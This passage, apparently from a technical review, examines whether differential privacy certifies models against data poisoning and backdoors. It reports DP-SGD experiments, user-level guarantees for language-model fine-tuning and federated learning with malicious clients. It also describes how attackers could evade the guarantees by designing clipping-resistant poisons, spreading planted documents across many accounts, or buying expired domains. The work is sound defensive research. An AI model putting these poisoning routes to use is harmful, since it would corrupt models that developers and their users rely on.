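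In that test the attacker had poisoned half of the class, or about 2,500 images. When the attacker poisoned only 10%, about 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at 1% or less, with an accuracy of 88.67%. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group formula is vacuous for seven or more changes. The defence therefore worked against about 70 times as many poisons as it takes to make the formula vacuous, and it lowered accuracy by less than three points.

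The attack's success depended on the training settings as well as on ε and the number of poisons. At ε = 1, the attack succeeded more often as the attacker poisoned more of the class. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or clipping threshold also changed the success rate, even when the noise multiplier stayed the same. With one combination of a low learning rate, high noise and tight clipping, the attack did unexpectedly well. Razmi and colleagues suspect that networks trained this way learned the simple, repeated patch more easily than the varied content of normal images.

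DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more in one experiment than in the other, but the two differ in too many ways to show why. *Witches' Brew* trained the whole network from scratch, while Razmi and colleagues used pretrained features, which greatly reduce the accuracy lost to private training. The first attack also targeted a single photograph, while the second targeted any image with the patch.

### Whether privacy is what protects the model

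In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue that differential privacy isn't itself a defence against poisoning. In their view, DP-SGD resists some attacks because it clips gradients, and clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee.

They tested objective perturbation first because it becomes ordinary training as ε grows, which isolates the effect of the privacy noise. The task was to tell handwritten threes from fives. To attack one test image, they replaced five training examples with mislabeled copies of it. They then compared the private model's loss on that image with the losses of ordinary models trained on clean and on poisoned data. A score of 0 means the private model did as well as the clean model, and a score of 1 means it did as badly as the poisoned one.

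The median score was 9.2 at ε = 2, 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the result worse. The private models also did worse on other images. In a related test, the images easiest to poison were also the ones that private models most often got wrong without any poisoning.

These scores don't show that noise gives the attacker more influence, because they include every increase in loss, whether from the poisons or the noise. Five poisons have a small effect on an ordinary model trained on thousands of digits, so a modest loss of accuracy from the noise can produce a very high score. A private model unaffected by the poisons could still score 27.

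Oprea and Jagielski chose this measure because a wrong answer is equally wrong whether poison or noise caused it. They point out that Ma and colleagues' theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. A defender deciding whether to use privacy needs a comparison with an ordinary model. The theorem and the experiment are compatible because noise can limit the error an attacker adds while increasing the total error.

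They then trained with clipping but without noise. At a clipping threshold of 0.2, the median score was 0.24, and clipping beat ordinary training in 60% of cases. Accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.7% without clipping. At a threshold of 0.05, the median score rose to 5.67 and accuracy fell to 88%, so tighter clipping isn't always better.

Clipping probably doesn't explain all of the protection. Razmi and colleagues kept the clipping threshold fixed and found that more noise reduced the backdoor's success, although it also reduced accuracy. Oprea and Jagielski cite Sun and colleagues (2019), who found that noise added protection beyond clipping in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. They suggest that noise may change how a neural network learns in ways the privacy guarantee doesn't describe.

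How well clipping appears to protect a model also depends on the attack used to test it. When Jagielski and colleagues audited training with clipping but no noise, an ordinary backdoor gave a measured ε of at most 0.11 on clothing images. The poison designed to withstand clipping gave 0.79 with the usual random starting weights and 4.54, the test's maximum, with fixed ones.

The same caution applies to the 500 patched images that DP-SGD resisted at ε = 2. Razmi and colleagues used a standard backdoor designed for ordinary training, and the attacker in *Witches' Brew* didn't know how the victim would train. Someone who designs poisons for DP-SGD might succeed with fewer poisoned images. From these experiments, a defender has good reason to expect protection against the tested attacks well beyond the certified count, but can't infer a number of poisons that is safe against every attack.

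An organisation that already needs DP-SGD for privacy gets any such protection without giving up anything more, but one concerned only with poisoning may do better without the noise. Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a method in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a final model. It defended best when they removed the privacy noise and accepted only labels that most of the models agreed on.

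## Guarantees for whole contributors instead of single examples

The comparison of certificates with attacks has so far treated each planted example as a separate change. But under differential privacy, the developer can choose what counts as a record. If everything from one account, website or device is a single record, then 250 documents from one account are one change, and the guarantee covers them without group privacy. This is the main reply to the claim that DP bounds are vacuous at realistic attack sizes. When 99% of training runs agree, pure DP covers one change if ε < 3.91, while covering 250 changes requires ε < 0.016. With Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of about 12 is small enough to cover one change.

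The privacy unit is whatever the developer counts as one record, and in user-level DP that unit is a contributor. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one user's data, however much of it changes, so an attacker who takes over an existing account makes one change. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines neighbours by adding or removing all of a user's text. A hijacked account then counts as two changes, because the user's original text is removed and the attacker's version is added.

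Some contributors supply far more records than others. Chua and colleagues trained models on Enron emails, where the median sender has two records and the largest has 5,049. An example-level guarantee would have to extend to 5,049 changes to cover the largest sender.

### Training with contributors as records

*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two ways to get a user-level guarantee. Both usually start by capping the number of examples each contributor may supply.

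The simpler way to protect whole contributors is to cap the number of examples from each one, then run ordinary DP-SGD, clipping each example's gradient separately and adding enough noise to hide the maximum number of examples one contributor can supply. The alternative is to sample contributors instead of examples. In Chua and colleagues' version, each step picks a random batch of contributors, averages the gradients of several examples from each, clips each average to length C, and adds noise to the sum. The clipping prevents any contributor from moving the sum by more than C, even with thousands of examples.

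A cap also forces an attacker to use more accounts. If each account may supply ten documents, placing 250 poisoned documents takes 25 accounts. But a low cap also discards honest data. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of examples per user worked well as a cap when each example was clipped separately, although up to half the users then lose some of their data.

A guarantee for whole contributors needs more noise because there are fewer contributors than examples. If a million documents come from 4,000 accounts with 250 documents each, the number of records n falls from a million to 4,000. By the earlier formula, 1/(nμ), the noise is then 250 times as large at the same μ. The developer would need a million accounts to get back to the original noise level.

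### The same noise under either unit

The developer can use a larger μ, however, because the attacker now makes one change instead of 250. Suppose each document contributes a number between 0 and 1 to a published average. Covering 250 documents at p = 0.99 through group privacy requires μ below 0.0093, so the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 1/(1,000,000 × 0.0093), or about 0.00011. Covering one account allows μ up to 2.33, and the standard deviation must be at least 250/(1,000,000 × 2.33), which is also about 0.00011.

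The two factors of 250 cancel. Changing the unit avoids the explosion of δ in the standard group formula, but an exact Gaussian calculation avoids that as well. At equal noise, the two methods cover different attacks:

| Documents planted | Cap of 250 per account, each document clipped | Each account averaged, then clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 250 from one account | Covered | Covered |
| 10,000 from one account | Covered, since the cap keeps only 250 | Covered |
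| 250 from 250 new accounts | Covered | Not covered (250 changes) |
| 2 from two new accounts | Covered | Not covered (2 changes) |

Averaging gives every account the same weight, so an account with one document can have as much influence as one with 250. In this example, capping and clipping single documents gives the stronger guarantee against poisoning. A developer would clip whole accounts only if that made the model more accurate.

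### When contributors resemble one another

Using each account's average can be more accurate because averages vary less than single examples. If each number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of an account's 250 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.032, so nearly all honest accounts have averages within a window about 0.25 wide. Clipping every account's average to that window cuts the required noise to about a quarter and also limits an attacker's average to the window.

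Levy and colleagues give algorithms that find such a window privately. For several learning problems, they prove that the error due to privacy falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples per user, and in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of users. Standard mechanisms and group privacy get no benefit from a larger m. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) found the same √m saving when estimating how often each of a set of symbols occurs. In *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023), Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues showed how to convert any example-level algorithm with approximate DP into a user-level one that needs roughly √m times fewer users for the same accuracy. With 250 examples per user, that is about 16 times fewer users, ignoring constants and logarithms.

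These savings depend on users having similar data. Levy and colleagues note that when users' data can differ arbitrarily, more examples per user bring no improvement. The privacy guarantee and any certificate built on it still hold in that case, but the model is less accurate.

A method by Asi and Liu (2024) adds less noise when users' average gradients lie close together, but on real text the averages seem to be too far apart for this to help in most settings. Chua and colleagues found that the averages would usually need to lie within about a tenth of the clipping threshold of one another. In the datasets they tested, the distance was about as large as the threshold itself.

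### Language models with user-level guarantees

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. They treated each email sender and each book as one unit. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better. The last row comes from runs with ten records per unit and no noise.

| ε per sender or book | Emails, each record clipped | Emails, each sender clipped | Summaries, each record clipped | Summaries, each book clipped |
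|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No privacy | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

The choice between the two methods hardly matters here, because Chua and colleagues used tight accounting for groups of records. Privacy itself has a much larger effect, raising perplexity on the emails from 18.64 to 33.36 at ε = 1. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers eight new senders at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8.

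In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) worked with hundreds of thousands of users and models of hundreds of millions of parameters. They derived exact user-level accounting for DP-SGD that samples and clips single examples. According to Ganesh and Charles, earlier calculations called for orders of magnitude more noise than necessary because they were based on the assumption that ε grows exponentially with the cap on examples per user, whereas under the new accounting it grows almost linearly.

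In their tests on Stack Overflow questions and answers and on news articles, sampling whole users usually gave better models than sampling individual examples, and both methods beat the model without fine-tuning. The two accounts of this work disagree about which method is better under strong privacy. The 2024 paper reports that sampling users is significantly better, while Ganesh and Charles say that sampling examples did better, at least on the news articles.

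All of these guarantees apply only to fine-tuning. For pretraining, McKenna and colleagues suggest treating the amount of data in their scaling laws as the number of users, which allows a rough estimate for VaultGemma. If its 13 trillion tokens came from 10 million websites, and each training step sampled about 518,000 sites instead of 518,000 sequences, covering one new site at p = 0.99 would take a noise multiplier of about 7, compared with the 0.61 that Google used. The guarantee would cover any amount of text from that site but would not extend to text from a second one.

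### Malicious clients in federated learning

User-level guarantees fit most naturally in federated learning, where each client, such as a phone or a hospital, keeps its own data. Xie and colleagues tested certificates against malicious clients and against individual poisoned examples.

In the user-level version, the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, which train it on their own data and return their updates. The server clips each update, sums them and adds noise. The guarantee requires an honest server but allows a malicious client to train on anything or send back an invented update. In some tests, attackers multiplied their updates by 50 or 100, but clipping still limited how far each update could move the model.

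In the instance-level version, each client runs DP-SGD on its own data, and the guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples. It holds only if malicious clients follow the training procedure, though they can choose their data freely.

Xie and colleagues evaluated both versions with two criteria. The first is the pointwise certificate, which they call certified prediction. The second is Ma and colleagues' lower limit on the attacker's expected cost, which they call certified attack inefficacy. At ε = 0.4, for instance, five malicious clients can't push that cost below about 13.5% of its clean value, minus a small term for δ.

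The main tests used two-label tasks: zeros and ones from MNIST, aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, and positive and negative tweets. The user-level tests had 200 clients for each image task and 805 for the tweets. On MNIST, certified prediction covered the largest number of malicious clients, about four of the 200, at ε = 0.63, where accuracy was 97.4%. On CIFAR-10, that number peaked at ε = 0.15, where accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 81.9% without privacy. On the tweets, it peaked at ε = 0.22, where accuracy was about 55%, barely better than guessing.

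The small number of clients limits these certificates. Xie and colleagues set δ according to the number of clients, which gave δ = 0.0029 for 200 clients. With that δ and ε = 0.63, their formula can't certify robustness to more than four malicious clients, even if every trained model predicts the right label with complete confidence. They also calculated the certified counts as if averages over 1,000 trained models were exact, and the counts shrink when the calculation allows for sampling error.

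Xie and colleagues also compared the two versions on MNIST at ε of about 0.4. The user-level version covered about five malicious clients, which they equate to roughly 1,250 poisoned examples, while the instance-level version covered about 12 examples. The comparison is loose because the instance-level test had only ten clients and a different δ. The figure of 1,250 is also based on 250 examples per client, but the user-level certificate doesn't depend on how many examples each malicious client holds.

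On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.32, certified accuracy was 48.5% with two malicious clients, 21.9% with three and 0.4% with five. With ten, certified accuracy was zero, but measured accuracy under the tested attacks stayed above 82%. The accuracy of ordinary federated training fell to about 51% under two of the same attacks.

The certificates covered fewer attackers when the data varied more between clients. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shared model's lower accuracy, which leaves a smaller margin between the two leading labels.

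### One attacker with many accounts

A user-level guarantee is stated in terms of accounts, but one attacker may control many of them. If someone spreads 250 documents over 250 accounts, k is 250 again. If the guarantee covers at most eight new accounts, as it did for the Enron senders at ε = 1, an attack that uses nine documents from nine accounts falls outside it.

The guarantee therefore depends on how well the developer can control who counts as a contributor. A group of hospitals can check that each member is a separate institution, but a website that lets anyone register with an email address can't easily check that each account belongs to a different person. Fees, identity checks or waiting periods would make accounts harder to get, but k would still be the number of accounts the attacker can obtain.

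### Copied text and shared pages

Suppose an attacker publishes a page and 40 other websites copy it. If the unit is the website, k is 41, even though the attacker controls only one site. Removing duplicates before training would bring k back to one if the developer finds every copy, including those with small changes, and keeps only one.

Another option is to assign each copy to more than one contributor. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *It's My Data Too* for data such as emails, which may contain private information about both sender and recipients. Their guarantee covers every email that a person sent or received. The developer first selects a subset of the emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times, then trains on it with DP-SGD. Finding the largest such subset is NP-hard, so they use a greedy rule. If the developer assigned each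 of the 40 copies to the original site as well as the copying site, all 41 pages would count as one change, so k would be one.

This requires knowing where the text came from. Emails list their senders and recipients, but a copied web page may not name its source. The guarantee also assumes that the number of examples and the contributors to each one stay fixed, and that only the content changes. An attacker may be able to change the number or the contributors as well, for example by sending someone so many emails that honest ones no longer fit within that person's limit. Ganesh and colleagues think practical attacks that do this are unlikely, but they leave the question open.

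A site that many people edit, such as Wikipedia, raises the opposite problem. If all of Wikipedia is one unit, k is one no matter how many malicious edits an attacker makes there, but Wikipedia then has no more weight in training than a small blog. If each editor's account is a unit, Wikipedia keeps its weight, and k is the number of accounts the attacker uses.

### Expired domains and unknown sources

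If each domain is a separate unit, k is the number of expired domains that one party buys. Someone who buys 100 domains already in an image dataset replaces the content of 100 records, which counts as 200 changes if the guarantee is for adding and removing records. Grouping the domains by owner would reduce k to one or two, but the developer would need to know who owned each domain on the day of the download, rather than when someone compiled the list. A buyer can also register domains under several names.

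When the source of documents is unknown, k depends on how the developer chooses to assign them to contributors. If each document counts as its own contributor, k is the number of planted documents, so the 250-document attack is 250 changes again. If all documents of unknown source count as one contributor, k is one, but clipping then limits the whole collection to the influence of a single contributor. If the developer leaves them out, k is zero, but the model learns nothing from them.

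Comments on web pages fall between these cases, because the site is known but the writer often isn't. If an attacker gets 250 poisoned comments into a corpus through 250 different sites, k is 250 when the unit is the site. It would be 1 only if the unit were the person and all 250 comments were traced to the attacker.
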